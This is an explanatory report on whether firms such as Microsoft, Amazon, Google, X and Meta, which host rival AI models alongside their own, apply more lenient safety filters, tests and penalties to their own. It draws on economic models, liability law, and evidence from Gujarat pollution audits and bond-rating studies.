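# Whether firms that both build and deploy AI police their own models more leniently

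## What it means for an AI host to police its own models

Microsoft builds artificial intelligence (AI) models and also runs one of the largest marketplaces for them. Customers of Azure, its cloud computing business, choose from a catalogue called Microsoft Foundry, which by Microsoft's count holds more than 11,000 models. Microsoft's own models are listed there alongside those of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Meta, xAI and many smaller developers. On 17 November 2026 the company launched seven new models of its own. Microsoft AI promised 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

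Microsoft also writes the safety rules for the models it sells. Customers must follow a code of conduct in which Microsoft forbids use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". The company decides which filters run by default, which models its reviewers examine before sale, and whether to cut off a customer who breaks the code. Any of those decisions can reduce a competitor's sales or Microsoft's own.

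A firm that hosts AI models, including its own, runs a hybrid platform, where it sells its own products beside those of rivals, as supermarkets with house brands do. The usual complaint against hybrid platforms is self-preferencing, which means that the owner treats its own product better than a comparable rival product because it owns it. Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, lists price, access to computing power, bundling and technical integration as ways a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI (Bologa 2026, in *AI Antitrust*). She does not list safety rules, but a host could also favour its own models through leniency, which means applying a weaker rule, test or penalty to the same conduct or the same level of risk.

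### Filters, tests and penalties

A host can be lenient at several points. The first in daily use is the guardrail, a filter or other control outside the model that checks its inputs and outputs and can block them. If someone asks a chatbot running on Microsoft's Azure for a way to injure themselves, a filter can block the request or the reply. Microsoft by default filters hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content on language models that customers reach through its hosted service. A lenient host would use a looser filter on its own model, or none.

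A safety evaluation tests how often a model produces harmful output or shows dangerous abilities. A tester might send a model 1,000 requests for harmful help and find that it complies with 80, an attack success rate of 8%. The tester has to choose the requests, the version of each competitor's model and the grading method, and each choice can change the result.

Hosts already run comparisons like this for skill. When Amazon (2026) launched its Ergo model on 1 December, it published scores on a software test it had built from work in its own businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 80.8 and Ergo 65.4. Amazon ranked its own model behind two competitors, so the result shows little sign of favouritism. But a safety evaluation run the same way would still leave all those choices to a company with a competing product.

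A platform enforces a rule when it warns, restricts, suspends or removes whoever breaks it. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft uses software that sorts prompts and answers by type and severity of harm and looks for recurring signs that a customer is breaching the code of conduct. If Microsoft then suspended that customer, that would be enforcement. On a social network, the chatbot itself can break the rules. When Grok, the chatbot on X, posts something that X's rules forbid, X must decide what to do about its own company's product.

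A host could test its own model strictly before launch and then do nothing when the model misbehaves in public, so evidence about how a host screens its models does not show how it penalizes them.

### Who hosts whom

Amazon and Google are in Microsoft's position or close to it. Microsoft sells its MAI models, and Google sells Gemini. Amazon sells its Nova models and now Ergo, which customers can rent through Amazon Bedrock, its model service (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). All three companies also sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

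In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) list five roles that cloud companies play in AI: they supply computing power to developers, give them a route to customers, invest in them, compete with them, and use AI heavily in their own products. Meyers and Bourreau judged the companies' influence on competition in AI positive on balance, and saw limited evidence that it had unduly constrained developers' choices. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project. The assessment also concerns only competition, and hosts in a competitive market can still be lenient about the safety of their own models.

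Two consumer companies, X and Meta, face a related conflict. X carries Grok, whose maker, xAI, merged with X in 2025 and now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. Meta puts its Meta AI assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Each owner has power through its rules for accounts, posts and messages, which also cover other companies' bots and AI-made images. Neither offers these networks as a catalogue for comparing models side by side.

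Anthropic and OpenAI are different because they mostly deploy only their own models. They too judge their own work and have reasons to be lenient, but neither runs a large platform that hosts competitors' models, so we can't compare how they treat their own models with how they treat a rival's. They matter more as companies that sell their models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in 2023 and about 44% from January to September 2026, according to prospectus figures reported by Lichtenberg. With that much of its revenue coming through competitors' platforms, Anthropic has a lot at stake in how those competitors apply the rules.

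### How much of a model a host owns

The simplest way to distinguish a platform's own models from rival models is by who built them. The platform's owner built its own models, while rival models are ones the platform offers but another company built. Even this distinction can be unclear when one company builds on another's model. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1, which makes quick choices inside other software, on top of Google's Gemma 4. If Decision-1.1 gives a dangerous answer, the cause may lie in Google's training or in Microsoft's.

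Investments and contracts further blur which models count as a host's own. Azure alone offers models with several degrees of Microsoft ownership, according to Microsoft's lists of the models it sells directly, its April 2026 documentation on partner models, *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) on the OpenAI stake, and Lichtenberg on the Anthropic shares.

| Model on Azure | Builder | Microsoft's stake in the builder | Whose terms of sale |
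|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Full ownership | Microsoft's |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | About 27% | Microsoft's |
| Selected DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | None | Microsoft's |
| Claude | Anthropic | Some shares | Anthropic's |
| Open models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | Many outside developers | Mostly none | The licence that comes with each model |

The OpenAI row is the awkward one because Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI (27%) than the OpenAI Foundation does (26%), but the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that by July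 Microsoft had begun moving some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models, although the two outside companies still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A safety rule that hurt OpenAI's sales on Azure would therefore help Microsoft's model business and harm its cloud business.

Amazon and Google have the same mixture of interests in Anthropic. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg adds that Amazon holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it could convert them all. These holdings carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class of stock, held mainly by business partners, and reports that a company organised by the co-founders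 has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. So Amazon gains when Claude sells but cannot tell Anthropic how to make it safer. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and describes the resulting conflicts as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes bias harder to measure. If an audit found Amazon equally lenient with its own model, Nova, and with Anthropic's Claude, Amazon might be even-handed, or it might be favouring both models because it profits from both. Comparing Nova with a model from a company in which Amazon has no stake would be a cleaner test.

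### Leniency is a comparison

Calling a host lenient toward its own model means claiming that it would have responded more strictly to the same conduct if someone else had owned the model. Nobody can observe one model under two owners at once, so every study needs a substitute for that comparison. The most common is a similar rival product on the same platform. Grok allows a better comparison because it is X's own model on X and a rival model in Microsoft's catalogue, so two hosts with opposite interests have to decide how to handle the same developer's work. The match is still loose, since a chatbot that posts in public carries different risks from a model that programmers rent. Ergo offers another comparison because Amazon lets anyone download it, so an outside tester can put it through the same filters and tests as its competitors.

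A host that worries about its reputation may instead police its own models more strictly than other developers' models, and a fair test has to allow for that result.

Some differences in treatment that look like leniency may arise because the models differ in risk. According to the catalogue entry for Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the model takes in and produces text, so it cannot break a rule about sexualised pictures. A competitor's image generator in the same catalogue could break that rule often. Comparing the number of penalties would then make Microsoft look biased even if it applied the rule equally to both.

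Filters raise the same problem. Suppose a host's filter blocks 2 of every 100 answers from its own model and 6 of every 100 from a rival's. If the host's model would give 2.5 harmful answers per 100 without the filter and the rival's would give 7.5, the filter catches 80% of the harmful answers from each, and the host is treating them alike. If both would give 7.5, the filter still catches 80% of the rival's harmful answers but only about 27% of the host's own. The block rates are the same either way, so only an independent measure of what each model would have said without the filter can distinguish the two cases.

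Contracts produce a second false signal when they give the safety duty to someone else. Microsoft applies its own responsible AI standards when it reviews the models it sells directly, while the makers of partner models "typically" validate their own. The direct group includes Microsoft's MAI models and selected DeepSeek models, which Microsoft did not build. Claude was in the partner group in April 2026, so an observer who compared it with MAI-Thinking-1 might attribute a difference in contracts to ownership. Comparing MAI with the selected DeepSeek models is fairer because Microsoft sells and reviews both. Customers also have some of the safety duty for every model in the catalogue, because Microsoft holds them responsible for choosing a suitable model and adding suitable protections.

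A host can follow the contract and still favor its own models, since it usually drafted the contract. If a platform created a lightly policed category and put only its own products there, it would be lenient by design, even if every later decision followed the rules. It therefore matters who drew up the categories and which models were placed in each.

Weak policing can also be mistaken for leniency toward a host's own models. A host that ignores most complaints will ignore complaints about its own chatbot too. If a platform takes no action when its own model does something dreadful, its policing has failed. This proves leniency only if the platform treated a rival's model more harshly for similar behavior, or would have.

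However, a host may police every model weakly because it owns one of them. It might drop a rule that its own model would fail. Every model on the platform would then be treated equally leniently, and a comparison within the platform would find no bias. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the host with hosts that have no model of their own, or with its own policing before it had one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

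Economic theory can show when a firm gains or loses by policing itself leniently, but not how large the effect is in practice. Field studies of inspectors come closer to the missing evidence on AI hosts, because researchers can change who chooses or pays an inspector and see whether the reports change. However, these studies cover work such as pollution audits, which differs greatly from testing a chatbot.

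Online stores carry thousands of their own and rivals' products, enough for statistical comparison. But researchers can observe how a store ranks and sells products more easily than how good they are, so it is again hard to separate favoritism from real differences in quality. Competition cases can establish why a company acted as it did because they draw on internal emails and experiments that statistical studies lack. However, authorities open these cases because something already looked wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common the conduct is. Most also concern ranking and market access, and address safety only marginally.

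The evidence from AI platforms addresses the question directly, but it is the most limited of all. It consists largely of the hosts' own documentation and publicly known incidents. Only the companies have the figures that would settle most of the argument, such as how often each filter blocks each model and how many warnings each developer has received.

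## Why owning a model could make a host more lenient, or stricter

When a host suspends a model, it loses the income from that model's customers but avoids the cost of any further harm the model would have caused. A host keeps the whole margin on its own model but only a commission on a rival's, so suspending its own model usually costs it more. Courts and the press also hold it more directly responsible for harm its own model does, so suspending that model also saves it more.

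A host's incentive to suspend a model also depends on where the customers would go next. Economists use "diversion" for the share of a suspended product's users who move to the seller's other product. If Microsoft removed Claude from its catalogue, some customers would switch to one of Microsoft's MAI models and others would buy Claude elsewhere. Microsoft would earn a full margin instead of a commission on each customer who switched.

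The last factor is the chance of being caught, because harm costs a host money only if someone notices it and traces it back to the model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a host earns 10 from each customer of its own model and 2 from each customer of a rival's. It bears all the harm from its own model but only a tenth of the harm from the rival's, where harm is the expected cost per customer in the same units as income. Suppose also that diversion, s, is the same in both directions and that the model customers move to is harmless.

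If the host suspends its own model, it loses 10 per customer and gets back 2 from each customer who moves to the rival's model. If a share s of customers move, its net loss is 10 − 2s per customer, so it suspends the model when harm exceeds 10 − 2s. If it suspends the rival's model, it loses 2 per customer and gains 10 from each one who moves to its own, so its net loss is 2 − 10s. But it avoids only a tenth of the harm, so it suspends the rival's model when harm exceeds (2 − 10s)/0.1.

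| Diversion (s) | Harm above which the host suspends its own model | Harm above which it suspends the rival's | Which model gets stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | Its own |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 15 | Its own |
| 0.10 | 9.8 | 10 | Its own, barely |
| 0.15 | 9.7 | 5 | The rival's |
| 0.20 | 9.6 | 0 | The rival's, for any harm at all |

With no diversion, the host tolerates twice as much harm from the rival as from itself. Once diversion (s) rises just above 0.10, the host becomes stricter with the rival than with itself, and beyond 0.20 it profits from suspending even a harmless rival. Diversion affects the rival's threshold so strongly because each customer who moves is worth five times as much to the host as before, while the host has little harm to weigh against that gain.

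The same calculation applies to milder decisions, such as how strict to make a filter. A strict filter also drives some customers away, and a host can consider where they will go before setting it.

Diversion probably differs a lot between platforms. In a catalogue of thousands of models, a customer who loses one rival model can often pick another, so the host's own model may gain little. Someone who loses a rival's chatbot inside WhatsApp finds Meta AI in the same app. Hosts could measure diversion from their own records, for instance by checking what customers did after an outage.

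Owning part of the rival has the opposite effect. Suppose a stake raises the host's gain from each rival customer from 2 to 5. With no diversion, the host would now tolerate harm of 50 from the rival, and it would remain stricter with itself until diversion reached about 0.42. This would describe Amazon's position toward Claude better than its position toward a developer in which it owns nothing. There is some evidence that cloud companies favour their partners, but it concerns the supply of chips, not safety. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had put a partner model developer's needs ahead of a startup's access to scarce chips.

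Secrecy affects whether a host favours its own model mainly when it hides more of one model's harm than the other's. If outsiders notice only half of the harm from either model, both thresholds double and their order stays the same, so the host is more lenient with both. If outsiders notice all of the harm from the rival's model but only half of the harm from the host's, the host's threshold for its own model rises to 20, and it is no longer stricter with its own model at any level of diversion. This one-sided secrecy is plausible because a host can keep its internal test results private, but its competitors have a strong incentive to test its models and publicise what they find.

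### Who pays for the harm

Whether a tenth is a realistic share depends partly on the law. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) summarises Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act as shielding platforms from liability for content that their participants create. In the EU, the Digital Services Act exempts platforms from liability for illegal content that users post, provided the platforms are not aware of it.

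Both protections concern other people's content. When a company's own chatbot writes something defamatory, the company can hardly claim that a user wrote it, so it has much weaker grounds for immunity than a host of ordinary posts. A cloud company that rents out a rival's model falls somewhere in between, because the rival built the model but the cloud company's computers produce the answer. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 without either case in mind.

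For physical goods, US courts have moved toward holding platforms responsible. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Amazon was not the seller of goods that outside merchants offered on its site. In 2020, a California court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for a defective laptop battery from an outside seller whose orders Amazon fulfilled. Another California ruling went further in 2021, covering a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the buyer. The law firm Buchalter (2026) reported in July that California courts now focus on a platform's practical role in getting a product to the consumer.

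A cloud company that runs a rival's model on its own machines and bills the customer plays a large practical role. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, the host's share of the harm could be far more than a tenth. They may well not, because those cases involved consumers injured by physical products, while most cloud customers are businesses with negotiated contracts.

EU law is moving in a similar direction for makers. The revised 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that injure people, while an online marketplace is liable only in narrower cases, such as when the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU. A host therefore still faces much greater liability for consumer harm from its own models than from its rivals' models.

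Narrowing the gap could make the host more lenient toward its own model than toward the rival, even though users would be safer. If a court raised the host's share of the rival's harm from a tenth to a half, the host would suspend the rival at harm of 4 instead of 20, even with no diversion. Its threshold for its own model would stay at 10. In this example, the host becomes stricter with the rival than with itself once its share passes a fifth, because its commission on a rival customer is a fifth of its own margin. So a researcher who found a host treating rivals more harshly after a change in the law could not conclude that its policing had got worse.

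### Reasons for an owner to be harder on itself

Harm caused by a host's own model can damage its reputation far more than harm caused by a rival's. If Claude gives dangerous advice to a customer on Azure, most of the blame will fall on Anthropic. If an MAI model gives the same advice, news reports will name Microsoft, which also sells Windows and Office. The damage to those businesses could exceed anything the model earns. If reputational damage doubled the host's loss from harm by its own model in the example, the threshold for suspending that model would fall from 10 to 5.

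The risk of losing customers makes a company more careful only if customers can find out how careful it is. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, explain this with a standard result about product safety. If buyers cannot observe how much care a company takes, more care does not bring in more buyers, so without liability the company takes as little care as it can. Liability may also be needed when the victim is a third party, since the company has no sale to lose. For example, a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with an image generator may never have been a customer of the company that runs it.

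An owner knows its own model better than a rival's. It has the training data, internal test results and unreleased versions, while for a rival's model it may have only the access any paying customer gets, plus whatever the contract provides. It can therefore test its own model more easily and should find more faults. It can also fix them by retraining the model. With a rival's model, it can usually only add a filter, warn the developer or remove the model from sale.

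An owner that repairs faults before launch will have little reason to suspend its own model later. But the access that lets it make those repairs also makes it easier to find a fault and not disclose it.

### Formal models of ranking and access

Economists have modelled hybrid platforms in detail, but mostly to study fees, ranking and access. The natural starting point is an argument from the Chicago School, a tradition in competition economics that is sceptical of claims that firms gain by excluding rivals. The argument is that a monopolist that controls something rivals need has no reason to shut out an efficient rival, because it earns more by charging that rival for access.

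The argument fails if the platform cannot charge enough. *Self-Preferencing and Foreclosure in Digital Markets* (Motta, 2022) shows this with a model of a search engine that lists two shopping comparison sites for free and then launches its own. Some shoppers reach the sites only through search. Because the search engine earns nothing from sending them to its competitors, it gains by hiding those sites. If half of the shoppers start from the search engine and shoppers care moderately about finding the site that suits them, hiding the competitors multiplies the revenue of the search engine's own site by 2.5 and cuts the benefit to shoppers by about 23%. In this model, launching the site helps shoppers by giving them more choice, and all of the harm comes from hiding the competitors.

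AI hosts charge for access, so they have less reason to exclude rivals than the search engine Motta describes. But platforms often commit to uniform fees, so they cannot charge a very successful seller more. Motta shows that such a platform may copy the seller's product and make the original perform worse. A platform may also hold back a company that could later help customers bypass it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell directly to businesses, so a cloud company could have this motive too.

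Motta, who was the European Commission's chief economist from 2013 to 2016 and worked on its Google Shopping case, models ranking and access but not harmful products. One of his observations still applies to safety rules. Regulators rarely let a utility refuse outright to serve a competitor, so utilities have found disguised ways to refuse, such as claiming "technical difficulties, insufficient capacity, or quality concerns". A host could use a safety concern in the same way, and outsiders would find it harder to dismiss.

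Economists disagree about whether banning platforms from selling their own products would help consumers. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, find that a ban can hurt consumers even when the platform would otherwise copy sellers and favour its own goods. In the cases they consider most realistic, preventing the copying and favouritism works better than a ban. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, in *Hybrid Platform Model*, find that a ban benefits consumers. In their model, a platform with a good product of its own charges outside sellers higher fees, so fewer of them stay and consumers have less variety.

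Competition between platforms may soften the conflict. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) finds that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers rather than to displace outside sellers. A host with that motive wants its rivals' models to stay, because a fuller catalogue brings in customers. None of these three economic models covers how a platform polices dangerous products.

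Two models from 2026 deal with AI directly. One, Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck*, considers a company that sells access to its AI model and also runs an application built on it. The company can give competing applications slower service, shorter input limits or fewer features. This gains customers for its own application, but the company loses access fees when competitors leave. Besanson finds that the company degrades competitors' service more when it earns a high margin on its own application, and less when access fees are high or competitors are quick to leave.

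Besanson then estimates that the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. These gaps are calculated from Besanson's model rather than observed, and some of the inputs are partly Besanson's own judgment. The paper presents them as a comparison of risks. Besanson also treats Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own, but Microsoft sells MAI models, so the assessment leaves out one of its reasons to favour itself.

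Besanson's paper comes closest to safety when it discusses developers that give their strongest model only to chosen partners. This gives the developers an advantage for as long as they withhold the model from everyone else, but it can also benefit society if the model is dangerous. Because the same decision can be both a real precaution and a way to hold back competitors, Besanson proposes that regulators presume a safety motive only if the developer meets conditions set in advance.

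Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *Expert Routing and Self-Preferencing on AI Platforms*, study routers, the software that decides which model answers each question. They assume a platform that owns a basic model and can pay for a better outside one, whose advantage grows as questions get harder. The platform uses the outside model when that advantage exceeds the outside model's price plus any private benefit the platform gets from using its own model.

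Suppose the outside model's advantage rises evenly from 0.1 on the easiest question to 0.9 on the hardest, and its price is 0.3. A neutral platform would send it the hardest 75% of questions. If the platform gained an extra 0.2 from each question it kept, it would send only the hardest 50%. This extra gain works like a tax on the outside model, and the lost traffic also deprives that model of the experience it needs to improve. A host could also keep more traffic by putting a stricter filter on the outside model, but Zhang and colleagues do not model harmful answers or filters.

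### Formal models of policing

Hua and Spier come closer to the question because they study a platform that polices harmful firms. Some firms are safe and others are harmful, and the harmful ones earn more from each interaction with a user, before any damages. The platform cannot tell them apart in advance and charges them all the same price, but it can pay for audits that catch some of the harmful ones.

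When harmful firms have too little money to pay for the damage they do, a higher price will not drive them away first. The platform then audits only if the damages it expects to pay for a harmful firm exceed the fee it collects from that firm. With a fee of 2, for example, it would not audit if it expected to pay 1, but might if it expected to pay 3. A platform with no liability does not audit. Too much liability leads it to audit more than is good for society, because it ignores the profits that the firms it blocks would have made.

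The result also depends on what users know. If buyers can see how thoroughly a platform audits and take full account of the danger, they pay less on a risky platform. The platform then has its own reason to audit, and liability adds nothing. Large companies that rent models through a cloud may be fairly close to this situation if the host tells them what it tests, but people who scroll past a chatbot's posts on X are not.

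The platform in this model sells nothing of its own, so its choice matches the host's treatment of a rival in the invented example when no customers switch to the host. If the platform also sold its own model, it would gain a second reward for blocking a rival, because some of the rival's customers would switch to it, and so it would audit rivals more. Whether it would audit itself less depends on how much of the harm from its own model it has to pay for.

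*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models liability, screening and a platform's own goods together. In this model, a platform left to itself accepts no liability for outside sellers, because sharing the cost would make those sellers invest less in safety. A law that makes the platform liable can help or hurt consumers, and it is less likely to help when the platform also sells its own goods. Liability encourages the platform to screen out sellers that could not pay for the harm they cause, but this screening applies to outside sellers, so we cannot infer from it how strictly a platform would examine itself.

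None of these models has a host choosing one safety standard for its own model and another for a rival's.

### Separating hosts from models, or making them neutral

The most direct remedy is structural separation, which would bar a host from selling its own models on its platform. In the United States, the proposed Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have placed a similar ban on dominant platforms selling their own products.

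Separation would make a host more even-handed, but it could also make it laxer. In the example with diversion of 0.15, an integrated host suspends its own model when harm reaches 9.7 and the rival's when it reaches 5. A separated host earns 2 from every customer and recovers 0.3 from those who switch when it suspends a model, so a suspension costs it 1.7. Because it bears only a tenth of the harm, it would let any model reach 17 before acting. The separated developers would still bear most of the harm and might withdraw a bad model sooner themselves. If they did not, users would get equal treatment of models but less protection. Making the host pay a larger share of the harm would solve this problem, and after separation the larger share would no longer tilt the host toward a model of its own.

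Ramzanali and Rajan instead want a neutrality rule that would bar companies selling access to AI models from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. The rule would also cover the seller's own products. Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Claude and competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the startup, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off its direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic cited limited capacity, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

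The Windsurf case was about access, and the proposal deals with model developers and the applications built on their models. A similar rule for clouds would be easy to write but harder to enforce on safety, because Ramzanali and Rajan sensibly allow exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A host could use such an exception to suspend a rival for a fault that it tolerates in its own model. To catch this, the rule would have to cover the exceptions too, and require the host to show that it applied the same safety standard to itself. The proposal's transparency requirements would be the natural place for that.

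Defenders of integration argue that these remedies would break up arrangements that serve customers well. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, contends that self-preferencing is often a normal part of competition and benefits consumers, as when a shop gives its own brand a good place on the shelf. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument more specific to AI. It models a merger between a developer and a separate company that adapts the developer's model for users. The merger removes the fee between the two and encourages more work on adapting the model. Consumers gain if the merged company learns a lot from working with that one model, but they can lose if it learns little, because the company is stuck with its own model when a rival's would have been cheaper to adapt.

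Owning the model may bring a similar advantage in safety. A team that controls both the model and the filter can design the filter around the model's known weaknesses and fix problems in whichever of the two works better. That would justify using different filters for different models, but not letting more harmful answers through from the host's own models.

Hagiu and colleagues' result favours rules on conduct over separation, but conduct rules can backfire too. Decarolis and Li (2026), in *Gatekeepers and Self Preferencing*, note that remedies against self-preferencing have sometimes made the problem worse. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Platform Bias*, treat self-preferencing and fees as substitutes, which suggests that a platform unable to favour its own product may charge its rivals more. In the example with no diversion, if the commission doubled from 2 to 4, the host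 would suspend a rival only when harm reached 40, rather than 20. The host would charge the rival more and police it less strictly, and the rival's users would bear the extra risk.

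## Field studies of inspectors with a stake in the result

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how AI firms police their own models. The best evidence that a conflict of interest changes what an inspector reports comes from a study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then measured the pollution again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

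In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to send the state pollution board an independent audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the board. On paper the system was strict. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

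Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that auditors had good reason to build a reputation for leniency, because factories could shop around for a favourable report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

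Working with the pollution board, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories around Gujarat's two largest cities for a new audit system. Most of the factories were textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

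The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors found only 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered in that range too.

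The pattern held across all the pollutants. These approximate figures follow from the study's estimates:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges' repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings at factories under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

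Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it. So the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system. When Duflo and colleagues also adjusted for each factory's actual pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, probably because far fewer readings had a matching repeat measurement.

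Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

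Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the board used its powers. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its responses to readings below one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty, so accurate safety tests of AI models may achieve little if nobody acts on the results.

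The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Inspection firms whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at factories that still hired them directly, which suggests that the risk of a check matters even when the client pays.

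### Applying the result to AI hosts

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between a host's own model and a rival's, because the same firms inspected similar factories under different incentives. It shows that a financial stake can make an inspector lenient. But none of the auditors owned a factory or competed with one, so the experiment does not show whether an inspector would also be harsh towards a competitor.

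The incentive also works differently inside a company. A Gujarat auditor that reported too much pollution could lose a client, while Microsoft decides its safety reviewers' pay and promotion and whether to publish what they find. A host could copy random assignment and central payment only by handing the work to outside testers. The experiment therefore applies more directly to outside reviewers hired by an AI developer than to a host's own staff.

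A large company may have more reputation to protect than a small audit firm. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should matter more in markets with only a few inspectors, but they say recent US history suggests that even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

Pollution is also easier to remeasure than model safety. The colleges could return to the same chimney, use the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. A chatbot's attack success rate depends on the requests a tester chooses, and the host may have changed the model or its filter between tests. However, a tester with access to the same version and settings can easily run the same requests thousands of times, while nobody can measure last week's smoke again. Repeat tests could therefore catch a host that misreported its score on a fixed test, but not one that chose an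 easy test for its own model.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

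When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save it about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the bond market would not explain that pattern, and it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

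The study covers one agency's switch half a century ago, and nobody assigned the payment system at random. The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. An AI host could similarly argue that its favourable report on its own model is more accurate, since it usually knows that model better than an outsider does. Testing this argument means checking whether such favourable reports predict later harm better than outsiders' reports do.

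*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found preliminary evidence that credit ratings paid for by investors can also be biased towards what those investors want. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated. If cloud customers paid for safety tests, the testers might similarly favour the models those customers already used.

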